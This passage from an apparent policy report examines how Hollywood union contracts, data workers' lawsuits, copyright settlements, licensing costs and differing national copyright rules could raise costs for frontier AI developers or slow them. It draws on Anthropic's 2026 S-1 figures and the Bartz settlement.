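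The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike from May 2 to September 27, 2023. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA struck from July 14 to November 9. Both unions wanted limits on AI as well as better pay.

The writers' AI terms mostly protect credit and fees. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio can't require a writer to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives the writer. It also can't use AI to generate a screenplay and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats that writer as the first author.

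None of this restricts training. Fortune (2023) reported that studios remained free to train AI on scripts they owned, and that the guild had left the issue to the courts. Writers kept only the right to argue that such training is illegal or breaks the contract.

SAG-AFTRA (2023) reported that 78.33% of voters approved the performers' contract. The contract's AI terms focused on digital replicas (computer-generated versions of a performer's voice or likeness), including when a producer needs the performer's consent to use one.

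The strikes could not directly slow AI developers, because the strikers did not work for them. Anthropic released Claude 2 during the writers' strike, and OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo during the actors' strike. The actors' strike may even have helped one AI project, by making actors who had lost their usual income more willing to work on it. Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that the company Realeyes recruited actors that summer, at $150 an hour, to record emotional expressions for training AI, with Meta as its client.

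### Contracts for video games and advertising

Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI. In March 2025 their union published both sides' proposals (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The union wanted its protections to cover every new use of a replica of a performer, even one based on an old recording. The companies wanted to cover only work recorded after the contract took effect, excluding the recordings they already had.

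SAG-AFTRA members approved a video game contract in July 2025 with 95% in favor, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*. Under the AI terms described in the same firm's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a company needs written consent for a specific use of a replica, must pay a voice actor for each generated line of about ten words, and must report its use within 90 days of a game's release. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA Members Vote In Favor Of Deal* adds that performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

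The union's 2025 contract for commercials deals with training more directly. SAG-AFTRA says it prohibits using performers' data to train AI without their consent, and SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* describes this as the first restriction of its kind. But the contract applies only to the advertisers and agencies that signed it. A performer may have no claim against a developer that copies a commercial from the web, because the developer didn't sign the contract and the advertiser usually owns the copyright.

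### The 2026 contracts

Writers, performers and directors all reached new agreements with the studios in 2026. Under the contract text published by WGA (2026), a studio must notify the guild if it sells a license to train AI on writers' work. If the guild asks, the studio must also meet with it to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. The guild can't block the license or insist on a share.

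The duty applies only if the license goes to an unaffiliated company, the studio receives payment, and the AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio could therefore give scripts to its parent company's AI division without telling the guild. Amazon Studios is covered by the contract, and Amazon trains its own models. A license for a model that a developer keeps for internal use would also be exempt, even if that model were the developer's most capable.

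The performers' contract has almost the same clause, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* explains that directors won similar transparency about training licenses. The performers also won limits on "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like human actors but do not resemble any particular person. Producers agreed not to put one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of voters approved the deal.

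| Contract term | What the employer must do | Effect on developers' training |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot count as a writer (writers, 2023) | Treat the human writer as the first author | None |
| Right to challenge training (writers, 2023) | Nothing unless the guild brings a claim | Depends on a later ruling |
| Consent and pay for replicas (video games, 2025) | Get written consent and pay for generated lines | None on general-purpose models |
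| Consent for training (commercials, 2025) | Ask performers before their data is used | Limits data from advertisers, but not scraped copies |
| Limits on synthetics (performers, 2026) | Notify the union and bargain | None directly, though studios may buy less AI |
| No replicas during a strike (performers, 2026) | Stop using replicas that need consent | None |
| Notice of training licenses (writers, performers and directors, 2026) | Tell the union about certain licenses | May make some licenses slower or more expensive |

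The unions were not bargaining to slow frontier development. In its summary of the 2026 deal, the WGA calls the health fund a key focus and projects at least $321 million in additional contributions. The summary's section on AI is two sentences long. A clause against frontier training would have done little for writers, since most studios have no say in how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models. The writers' and performers' contracts last until mid-2030, and Hollywood contracts normally prohibit strikes during their term.

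### Data workers' cases in Kenya

The best-known cases in Kenya come from people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi. Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Meta in 2022, alleging exploitation and retaliation for trying to organize a union. In 2023 more than 180 moderators sued over losing their jobs when Sama stopped moderating for Meta. Doctors later diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder.

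Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and allowed both cases to proceed. Neither had reached a final judgment by mid-2025. Although the cases are about a social network, the ruling matters to AI developers because they also hire data workers through contractors abroad.

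OpenAI was one of Sama's clients. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that Sama's workers had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to detect such material. In July 2023 several of the workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate.

Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. OpenAI still finished training GPT-4 that August and released ChatGPT in November. The contracts were worth about $200,000. Even at ten times that price, they would have come to $2 million, or 0.4% of the estimated computing cost of a frontier training run today. The lost work was for a safety filter, so failing to replace it could have made OpenAI's chatbot less safe rather than less capable.

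Moderation work has also moved in response to the disputes. In 2025 *The Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that a Meta contractor was employing moderators in Ghana, where lawyers were preparing similar claims.

### Wage suits in the United States

American data workers have mostly sued over whether they are employees. In an early case, workers said CrowdFlower, which divided labeling jobs into small online tasks, paid them less than the minimum wage. The company settled for about $585,000 in the mid-2010s.

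The recent suits involve much larger suppliers. Workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and January 2025, claiming that it had underpaid them and wrongly classified them as independent contractors. Other Scale workers sued over psychological harm from disturbing material. In May 2025 a worker sued Surge AI, another leading supplier, over worker classification. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale's pay practices the same month. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether these workers were employees.

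Data workers may have little leverage, as a dispute involving Google's raters suggests. *Wired* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rated and edited answers from Google's AI, had laid off more than 200 people during a conflict over pay and conditions. Two of them complained to the National Labor Relations Board. Google released Gemini 3 in November. But a contractor can lay off the people it needs least, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if all the raters walked out.

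### How much frontier training depends on human feedback

In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

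A small amount of data work can make a large difference. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT with help from about 40 contractors. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters.

Developers can't rely on stockpiled comparisons, because a reward model becomes less reliable as the main model's answers change. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, using recent versions of the model. A strike by all of a developer's raters could therefore disrupt this kind of training within weeks.

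Other kinds of feedback depend less on a steady labor supply. Anthropic showed in 2022 that a model could judge which answers were less harmful by applying written principles. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by practicing on automatically checked tasks, without human examples of reasoning. Its score on a difficult math competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

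Experts remain important where a program can't check the answer. They may write a task and a detailed marking scheme, which another model uses to grade thousands of attempts. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, 262 physicians helped produce more than 48,000 marking criteria. Developers can also use similar criteria in training.

Higher pay would probably not stop this work. Suppose a developer commissions 100,000 tasks, each taking an expert four hours at $100 an hour, for a total of $40 million. Tripling the pay would add $80 million, or 16% of the estimated computing cost of a frontier training run. The developer might commission fewer tasks or use each one more often.

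A strike by every qualified expert would be more serious, but it would be very hard to organize. The work is spread across many suppliers and countries, and much of it is part-time. American independent contractors have no federal right to bargain collectively, and competition law may treat a joint refusal to work as price-fixing. If only one supplier is disrupted, developers can switch to another. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved work away from Scale, although Google had reportedly planned to pay it about $200 million that year. OpenAI still released GPT-5 in August, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Scale's competitors could take over the work, but they could not have done so if their own workers had been on strike too.

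A strike could also slow the training that makes models safer while training in coding and hacking continues, because programs can check whether code runs or whether a model has broken into a test computer. It is harder to check automatically whether a model is honest or gives sound advice to someone in distress. Some of Matthew Barnett's critics say strikes by data workers would also cut off the human ratings that alignment research mostly needs. AI feedback could replace some of those ratings, but people would still need to check the AI's judgments.

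### Unions and frontier safety laws

SAG-AFTRA has supported at least one bill aimed directly at catastrophic risk. In September 2024 it urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and to be able to shut those models down. The harms it covered included mass casualties and attacks causing at least $500 million in damage. More than 100 actors, directors and other entertainment figures also signed a letter supporting the bill.

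On September 17, at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters, Newsom signed two union-backed bills that set consent rules for digital replicas, one covering performers' contracts and the other covering dead performers. On September 29, he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. AI developers had opposed SB 1047 much more strongly than the replica bills, so the different outcomes do not show that the union traded one for the other.

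Creators' concerns may have helped frontier safety laws in 2025, when Congress considered blocking state regulation of AI for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise but then abandoned it, partly because she feared it would weaken protections for artists. Tennessee has a law against unauthorized copies of musicians' voices. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal, and that September California passed SB 53, a frontier safety law that the proposal might have blocked. Unions and AI safety groups had opposed the proposal, but so had many state officials and children's advocates.

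There is little public evidence that these alliances diverted safety groups into campaigns over pay and consent. The unions would have pursued those goals anyway. By supporting the Pro-Human principles in 2026, SAG-AFTRA also backed a proposed ban on superintelligence, which would limit frontier development far more directly than any of its contracts.

Most of the unions' other work on AI concerns their members' rights. The WGA's list of recent policy actions includes court briefs on copyright and support for bills on training-data disclosure and AI labels, but no bill on catastrophic risk. SAG-AFTRA also works with developers. In a statement reposted by Fanboy Factor, it described months of talks with OpenAI about protecting performers and welcomed the company's willingness to address their concerns.

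The brief that the performers' and writers' unions filed against OpenAI in October 2026 has a similar purpose. In it, they argue that unlicensed training harms "the countless professionals behind the work" (Phillips, 2026, *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*). The unions say they are defending more than 250,000 entertainment and media workers (Fischer, 2026, *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft*). Many others who filed briefs on the same side ask for licensing. The talent agency WME states that AI companies should be able to keep using creative work if they license it.

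## What the claims cost and who can afford them

Most of the publishers and unions pressing these claims would accept payment, so the effect on development depends heavily on what AI developers can afford. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed its finances by filing an S-1, the document an American company submits before it first sells shares to the public (an initial public offering, or IPO). Outsiders can now compare those finances with the copyright settlement Anthropic is paying, the largest in AI.

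### The Bartz settlement and Anthropic's accounts

*Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $1.5 billion settlement with authors equals about 1.1% of the cash and short-term investments and 0.2% of the commitments.

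The same sum was a much heavier burden when Anthropic agreed to it in 2025. The company was private and did not publish its cash balance, but later figures allow an estimate. Anthropic had raised only about $30 billion before 2026, then brought in $110.8 billion of financing in the first half of that year. Subtracting that financing and the $3.9 billion its operations generated from the June balance leaves about $17 billion at the end of 2025. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because this estimate ignores what Anthropic spent on equipment in those six months.

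| Measure of Anthropic's finances | Amount | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | 125% |
| Revenue, all of 2025 | $4.6 billion | 33% |
| Estimated cash, end of 2025 | $17 billion | 9% |
| Money raised before 2026 | $30 billion | 5% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | 9% |
| Cash, June 2026 | $131.7 billion | 1.1% |
| Computing commitments | $800 billion | 0.2% |

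The shares differ so much because the settlement was a fixed sum and Anthropic grew quickly. Anthropic also announced a $13 billion funding round three days before the settlement amount became public. Without that money, the payment would have taken a far larger share of its cash.

Anthropic could also pay in installments. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the company paid $450 million in August 2026 and owed the last $450 million by September 2027, or within 30 days of a large enough fundraising. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the IPO made the last payment due early. That payment is about 0.6% of the $81.3 billion the IPO raised.

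AI Humanist's *How an OpenAI IPO could benefit authors, artists and other creators* argues that Anthropic settled partly because investors feared a ruling could bankrupt it. They feared the theoretical maximum award of about $1 trillion, which Anthropic could not have paid in 2026 either. A richer company can more easily afford a settlement, but it may be just as unwilling to risk a trial.

### What the S-1 tells investors about copyright

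*Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the copyright passage from Anthropic's IPO filing. Anthropic tells investors that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training modern AI models. It says it believes in good faith that its use of training data is fair use, but warns that it could still be liable.

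The statement of good faith may help Anthropic argue that any infringement was not willful. But a statement from 2026 is weak evidence of what Anthropic believed when it downloaded pirated books in 2021.

Some open-source licenses require credit to the original programmer, and others require people who distribute modified versions to release their code on the same terms. Courts have not settled whether training a model triggers those conditions, so even openly licensed code carries some legal risk.

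Risk factors fill 94 of the filing's 335 pages. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to keep investors from later accusing them of hiding one, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects to lose. Before the filing, Tamlin Bason of Bloomberg Intelligence said in City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* that copyright suits were a central risk to AI share offerings because the possible liability was so hard to quantify. Bason thought Anthropic could largely remove that risk by settling its remaining disputes.

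Anthropic went public while the music publishers' suits were unresolved. It planned to raise an estimated $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*, and the offering brought in a third more. Some of that money went to existing shareholders, who were also selling shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors who had read the warning about copyright still bought the shares.

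### What licensing at scale would cost

Unlike a settlement, a license adds to the cost of each new model. Developers and publishers rarely disclose their license terms, so most known prices come from press reports.

| Deal | Reported price |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Google and Reddit, 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| Amazon and the New York Times, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
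| OpenAI and Dotdash Meredith, 2024 | At least $16 million a year |
| Microsoft and HarperCollins, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years |

*AI Copyright Litigation v. Licensing*, a survey by Argyle, Bradley and other law students at Tulane University, cites a report that OpenAI pays the most prominent publishers more than $10 million a year. Some of these deals also cover uses other than training, such as displaying articles in a chatbot's answers.

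These prices allow a rough estimate of what one developer would pay to license the text that people most often sue over. Suppose it buys:

- 500,000 books, about the number covered by the Bartz settlement, at the HarperCollins price. This costs $2.5 billion for three years, or about $830 million a year.
- The archives of 100 news publishers at an average of $10 million a year each, for $1 billion a year. The average is probably too high, since only prominent publishers have reportedly received that much.
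- Posts from ten large online platforms at Reddit's price, for $600 million a year.

The licenses would cost about $2.4 billion a year, excluding music, pictures and video. For a developer that trains one frontier model a year, that is nearly five times the $500 million of computing for a current training run, though computing for one run is only a small part of what a frontier developer spends. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, and the licenses would cost less than 4% of that.

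The estimate also assumes that prices stay the same. Publishers agreed to current prices while they risked losing in court and getting nothing. If courts required permission for training, publishers could ask for more. A developer could respond by dropping the sources that helped its models least, and any one publisher would have trouble proving that its archive was essential.

A rule requiring permission for every web page would be far more expensive. Reuters reported in 2024 that text for AI training sold for about a tenth of a cent per word. Qwen3's training set of 36 trillion tokens contains roughly 27 trillion words, assuming three words for every four tokens. At that rate it would cost $27 billion, about a fifth of Anthropic's cash in June 2026. Bulk web text would probably sell for less than the selected datasets behind the Reuters figure, but a developer couldn't license a page at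 any price if its owner is unknown or never replies.

The Bartz settlement's price per book is also not a reliable guide to the price of a license. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* quotes lawyers who thought early court victories gave the authors leverage that other plaintiffs lacked.

### Whether license fees protect incumbents

Anthropic's history supports EFF's warning that the copyright cases could leave AI's future to the richest companies. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. A licensing bill of $2.4 billion a year would have been about six times its 2024 revenue, while Google could have paid it easily. Incumbents could also fall back on their existing models and on synthetic data.

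The license fees would matter less to a start-up that adapts an open-weight model or trains a small one for a narrow task. They would also make little difference to a company that already can't afford a frontier training run. The companies most likely to be shut out are those that could raise enough money for chips but not for both chips and licenses. Their exit would not necessarily delay the leading developer.

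Universities face a different problem because much of their work earns no revenue to cover license fees. MIT (2026) describes a study that used the text of articles and information about their publishers to train a model to detect fake news. If American researchers needed a license from every newspaper in such a study, they would probably use fewer newspapers or drop the project. The EU's exception for research organizations avoids this problem, which shows that a country can make companies pay for training without making universities pay too.

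For open-data projects, getting permission to share text is often a bigger obstacle than the price. The Common Pile is useful because anyone can download and share its text. A newspaper that sells its archive to OpenAI has every reason to forbid OpenAI from passing it on, and letting an open project give the archive away could cost the newspaper all its later sales. The Dutch and Norwegian agreements with news publishers show that public projects can get copyrighted text, but both had government support and neither lets everyone copy the articles.

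Rights holders reply that free use of their work subsidizes the largest companies. They argue that an AI developer that pays for chips, electricity and engineers should also pay for writing. If four frontier developers each avoided paying $2.4 billion a year, the annual subsidy would be $9.6 billion. A start-up can use the same text for free, but it gains much less because it has fewer chips and customers.

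Free use of copyrighted work also hurts start-ups that pay for licenses. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit founded by the composer and former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies companies that train generative models only on material they have permission to use. A certified music start-up has to recover its license fees from customers, while a competitor that scraped the same kind of music can charge less.

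The FTC told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that training on creators' work without consent could be an unfair method of competition. It also warned that large technology companies could strengthen their dominance by buying exclusive licenses. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI on unfair terms. Publishers complain that they cannot keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without losing search traffic. If they are right, Google's market power lets it get material for free in a way a start-up could not.

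The two sides would disagree less about a fee based on the buyer's revenue. At a royalty of 3%, a start-up with $5 million in revenue would pay $150,000 a year, and Anthropic would pay about $2 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. Creators would get paid without a large fixed cost for new companies. But the royalty would need a collecting society or a statute to set the rate and divide the money. It would also do even less to slow development, since a company would owe little until it was earning a lot.

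### Who receives the money

License money goes first to the rights holder, who is often not the author. HarperCollins offered to split its $5,000 equally with authors who agreed to take part. The Authors Guild objected that authors should get most of the money, because a publisher selling a training license acts more like an agent than the producer of a book. The Bartz settlement also defaults to an equal split for most trade books. According to Entangled Text, the first payments are about $2,203 per book, so an author would get about $1,100 with an equal split.

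Academic authors have often received less and had no choice. Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI licenses in 2024. Some of its authors learned from news reports that the company had licensed their work, and had no way to opt out. News companies usually own what their staff write, so they can license it without asking the reporters. *Le Monde*, however, agreed to give its journalists a quarter of the revenue from its AI deals. Reddit keeps the money from licensing its users' posts.

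Publishers answer that they paid for the editing, reporting and legal work behind these archives, and that no AI company would negotiate with thousands of individual writers. These are reasonable grounds for giving publishers a share, but not for deciding how large it should be.

Who owns the rights also affects whether a claim can slow development. Many individual creators would prefer to refuse consent, as Remmelt Ellen hoped they would, but a publicly traded publisher with a large archive has a strong reason to sell. So where publishers control the rights, a court victory is more likely to raise a developer's costs than to cut off its data.

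### When a cost would limit training

A recurring cost starts to limit training when a developer can no longer cover it from its own business and investors will not make up the difference. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $8 billion a year at that pace. Licenses costing $2.4 billion a year would use up less than a third of that. If licenses cost more than $8 billion a year, Anthropic would have to draw on its savings, raise more money or cut other spending.

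A royalty could reach that level. GEMA has proposed that providers of music generators pay 30% of their net revenue. Applying that rate to all of Anthropic's revenue would cost the company about $20 billion a year. No court has ordered a similar royalty for a general-purpose model, and songwriters would have trouble justifying a claim to 30% of what companies pay for coding help.

A one-time bill would have to be larger, probably tens of billions of dollars, to force Anthropic to choose between paying it and buying computing power. That threshold is lower than Anthropic's cash balance suggests, because its $800 billion in commitments far exceeds the cash it holds. But those commitments may also protect training, because if Anthropic has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, it will probably cut other spending first.

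No pending claim against Anthropic comes close to that level. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* quotes the music publishers as predicting that their second suit would be among the largest non-class-action copyright cases in the country. But the $3 billion at stake is the statutory maximum for 20,000 songs, and it equals 2.3% of Anthropic's cash in June.

The limit on privacy fines depends on a company's turnover in the previous year, so it lags behind a fast-growing developer's revenue. A fine on Anthropic in 2026 could not exceed about $184 million, or 4% of its 2025 revenue. If its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third, the limit for 2027 will be about $2 billion. Back pay for data workers would probably cost less than that. In the earlier example, it was $200 million for 10,000 raters.

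The news publishers' case against OpenAI is the only pending claim that could far exceed these levels. The minimum award of $8.1 billion would be a serious expense, but it is about the cost of one next-generation training run in the upper part of the projected range. The most a court could award without finding willful infringement is $324 billion, which no AI developer could pay from its cash. The publishers would have to win on every disputed point to get that much.

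Even an award that OpenAI could not pay might not stop its training. In 1985 a Texas jury awarded Pennzoil $10.5 billion against Texaco, a rival oil company. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in 1987, kept selling oil during the proceedings, and settled for $3 billion. Bankruptcy could give OpenAI similar protection while it negotiated, and the publishers would have little reason to close down a business whose future earnings would pay them. If OpenAI did fail, another developer could buy its models and hire its researchers.

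When financing is tighter, smaller costs begin to matter. AI-related shares dropped sharply in the fall of 2026, and Parekh reports that some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion for Anthropic instead of the earlier $2 trillion. Anthropic's revenue growth had also slowed to 45% a quarter, after revenue more than doubled the quarter before. The company still raised more than it had planned, so the weaker market did not leave it short of money for licenses or settlements.

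OpenAI is in a harder position. Parekh expects its IPO in 2027, when investors may still be waiting for the outcome of the New York case. If they demanded a lower share price or delayed the sale, copyright claims could reduce OpenAI's budget for chips before any court had ordered it to pay. An appeal would also be expensive, because the bond typically requires collateral worth the whole award, plus a yearly fee of 1% to 2%. Even the minimum award of $8.1 billion could tie up that much in assets and cost $81 million to $162 million a year until the appeal ended.

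## Whether restrictions move development to other countries or firms

A developer facing ruinous damages or a ban on using certain text could try to train its models in a country where that use is legal. Even if it doesn't move, a competitor elsewhere might overtake it. AI companies and the American government both cite this possibility to argue against strict copyright rules. The strength of their argument depends on how much national rules differ and on what else a frontier developer needs besides legal permission.

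### The rules in seven places

| Place | Rule on training with copyrighted work in late 2026 | Frontier models built there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Courts decide case by case under fair use | Yes |
| EU | Companies may copy works for analysis unless the owner opts out | No, though the French company Mistral trains large models |
| United Kingdom | The exception covers only noncommercial research | Partly, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London |
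| Japan | Companies may copy works for analysis, and owners cannot opt out | No |
| Singapore | Companies may copy works they can lawfully access, even if a contract forbids it | No |
| India | An interim ruling treats training as lawful | No |
| China | No settled rule | Close behind the frontier |

Of the seven, only the EU expressly extends its copyright standards to models trained elsewhere. The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers’ copyright fight* (2026) explains that Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Recital 106, part of the law's introductory text, applies this duty to any model placed on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

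In December 2024 the British government proposed a more permissive rule that would let companies train AI on works whose owners had not opted out. Musicians and writers campaigned against it. The government said in March 2026 that it would make no immediate change, according to Pinsent Masons' *Training AI on copyrighted content is not infringing, says Trump administration*.

In India, the news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its articles until a trial. Justice Amit Bansal refused in July 2026, finding that OpenAI's training appeared to be fair dealing, a narrower exception than fair use. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Bansal also thought an injunction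 would harm the growth of AI, especially the language models that Indian companies are developing. The ruling is preliminary, and a government committee has instead proposed that developers be allowed to train on any work they have lawfully accessed but be required to pay royalties.

China's rules are stricter on paper than American companies tend to suggest. Regulations from 2023 require providers of public AI services to use lawfully obtained data and respect intellectual property. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes but left open whether training on copyrighted work without permission is legal. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, describes the disagreement behind that decision. Some of those consulted compared training to human learning and thought that getting permission from so many scattered copyright owners would cost too much.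 Others replied that models can reproduce works or compete with them, and that Chinese copyright law has no exception that covers training.

The guidelines are clearer about personal data. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (Liu, 2026) reports that a developer can generally train on lawfully public personal information, within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused, but needs consent if the use would seriously affect the person's rights. A developer that denies infringing copyright also has to produce evidence of where its training data came from and how it trained the model. Chinese copyright owners do sue, and Cailian Press's *大模型“吃”了全网的语料 “合理使用”与侵权的边界如何划清？* (2026) mentions a Shanghai court's November 2025 ruling over a model and the characters of a popular fantasy series.

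Japan's copyright exception has been in force since 2019 and Singapore's since 2021, yet neither country has produced a frontier model. Singapore's national AI program builds its SEA-LION models largely by further training open models from American and Chinese companies. Permissive law is therefore not enough to attract frontier development. This doesn't show that developers would stay in the United States after a severe defeat in court, because no American court has yet given them a reason to leave.

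### The case against a strict American rule

OpenAI (2025) made the best-known version of the displacement argument in proposals it sent to the White House that March. It wrote that Chinese developers will have unrestricted access to data, including copyrighted data, and that if American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy*, 2025).

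Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle*, argue that developers can't build a model like ChatGPT without copying vast amounts of text, and that licensing all of it would be practically impossible even for the richest companies. Meanwhile, the Chinese government is opening public datasets to developers, setting up exchanges where companies can trade data, and training people to label it. Its 2023 regulations do not cover models that aren't in public use, including those for industry and research. DeepSeek cited Anna's Archive, a collection of pirated books and papers, as a source for one of its models, which Hwang and Levine take as a sign that Beijing cares more about what models say than about copyright.

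They expect developers to leave the United States for countries such as Japan, Singapore and Israel if American courts rule against them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Don't Let Copyright Kill American AI* (2024) warns that American AI developers could become "guns for hire" for firms in such places, and that if American AI companies moved overseas, the tens of billions of dollars venture capitalists have committed to them could be lost. Levine works at the foundation, so the two articles are not independent.

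The argument is that a strict American rule would only change who brings skilled researchers and copyable text together, without reducing the world's supply of either. On this view, someone worried about catastrophic risk who supported the rule would give up influence over frontier development without delaying it.

The US government made a similar argument on September 1, 2026, in the consolidated case against OpenAI. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argued that rules hindering a strong AI industry "threaten national security and give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries" not bound by the same rules. It also warned that license fees could leave training to the largest technology companies. A spokesperson for The New York Times replied that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies, which simply needed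 to pay fairly for what they used.

The statement does not bind Judge Stein. The government is not a party to the case and filed the statement under a statute that lets Justice Department lawyers tell a court about the country's interests. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, compares it to an outsider's brief that needs no permission, and notes that the judge is "still free to ignore it". Another court has already ruled against the side the statement favored. Ross Intelligence drew the Third Circuit's attention to the statement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, but lost its appeal four weeks after the government filed it. Ross's search tool was not generative AI, though, so the statement applied to it less directly.

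The government's claim is also weaker than OpenAI's. In a footnote, the Justice Department takes no position on whether licensing would be feasible. It says a licensing requirement would at least hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage, whether or not it threatened the industry's existence. That disadvantage could be a few months' delay or higher costs, either of which would be very different from losing the race.

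### Whether developers would move

No frontier developer is known to have moved its training because of copyright or privacy law. Companies have planned large data centers abroad, including OpenAI's projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway, but mainly to get electricity, investment and customers. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has offices in California and Tel Aviv, and said it chose them because its founders had roots in both places and could recruit good researchers there.

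Moving a whole company would be expensive. A data center that uses a gigawatt of power costs roughly $50 billion to build and equip, about 20 times the $2.4 billion annual licensing bill estimated earlier. Getting the land, power supply and chips also takes years. Developers have already committed to computing capacity in particular places, and they would often have to keep paying for it after they left. Hwang and Levine write that the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputers. They use the figure to show what the country could lose, but it is also a reason to expect developers to stay.

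A developer might not need to move the whole company, however. The copyright claims mainly concern pretraining, so it could collect the text and pretrain the model abroad, then bring the weights home for reinforcement learning. If renting foreign chips cost 20% more, a training run with a computing cost of $500 million would cost an extra $100 million, far less than $2.4 billion for licenses. Developers would have a strong incentive to do this if American courts required licenses for everything. They would still have to find enough chips in one place, and only a quarter of the world's AI supercomputers are outside the United States, including those in China.

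The legal benefit of pretraining abroad is also uncertain, partly because it depends on what the model's weights contain. American copyright law generally doesn't cover copying done entirely in another country. But bringing the weights into the United States could infringe American copyright if they contain copies of books, as the Munich court found for song lyrics. The developer would probably be safe if the weights contain only learned patterns, as the London court found for an image generator.

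Researchers are more mobile than data centers. Many change employers often, and a company can hire people in London or Tokyo without moving its computers. Money is even easier to move, but it has mostly gone to existing developers rather than to countries with lenient copyright law. For example, investment funds from the Gulf states have bought shares in American AI companies. Researchers and investors would probably follow a developer that moved its computing, but they can't replace the chips the developer would leave behind.

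### How far a strict country can reach

A country with many customers can influence how developers train models abroad, even if they don't relocate there. If EU customers supplied 15% of Anthropic's revenue, leaving the EU market would cost the company about $10 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. Respecting opt-outs did little harm in the training experiments, so a developer that had to choose would almost certainly respect them. The EU's rule can spread to other countries because it requires so little. If the EU required a license for every work, more companies might leave its market.

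A company can also keep one product out of the EU while selling others there. In 2024 Meta withheld from European users its models that handle both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europe's rules affected where Meta offered the models, but Meta still built them and made them available elsewhere.

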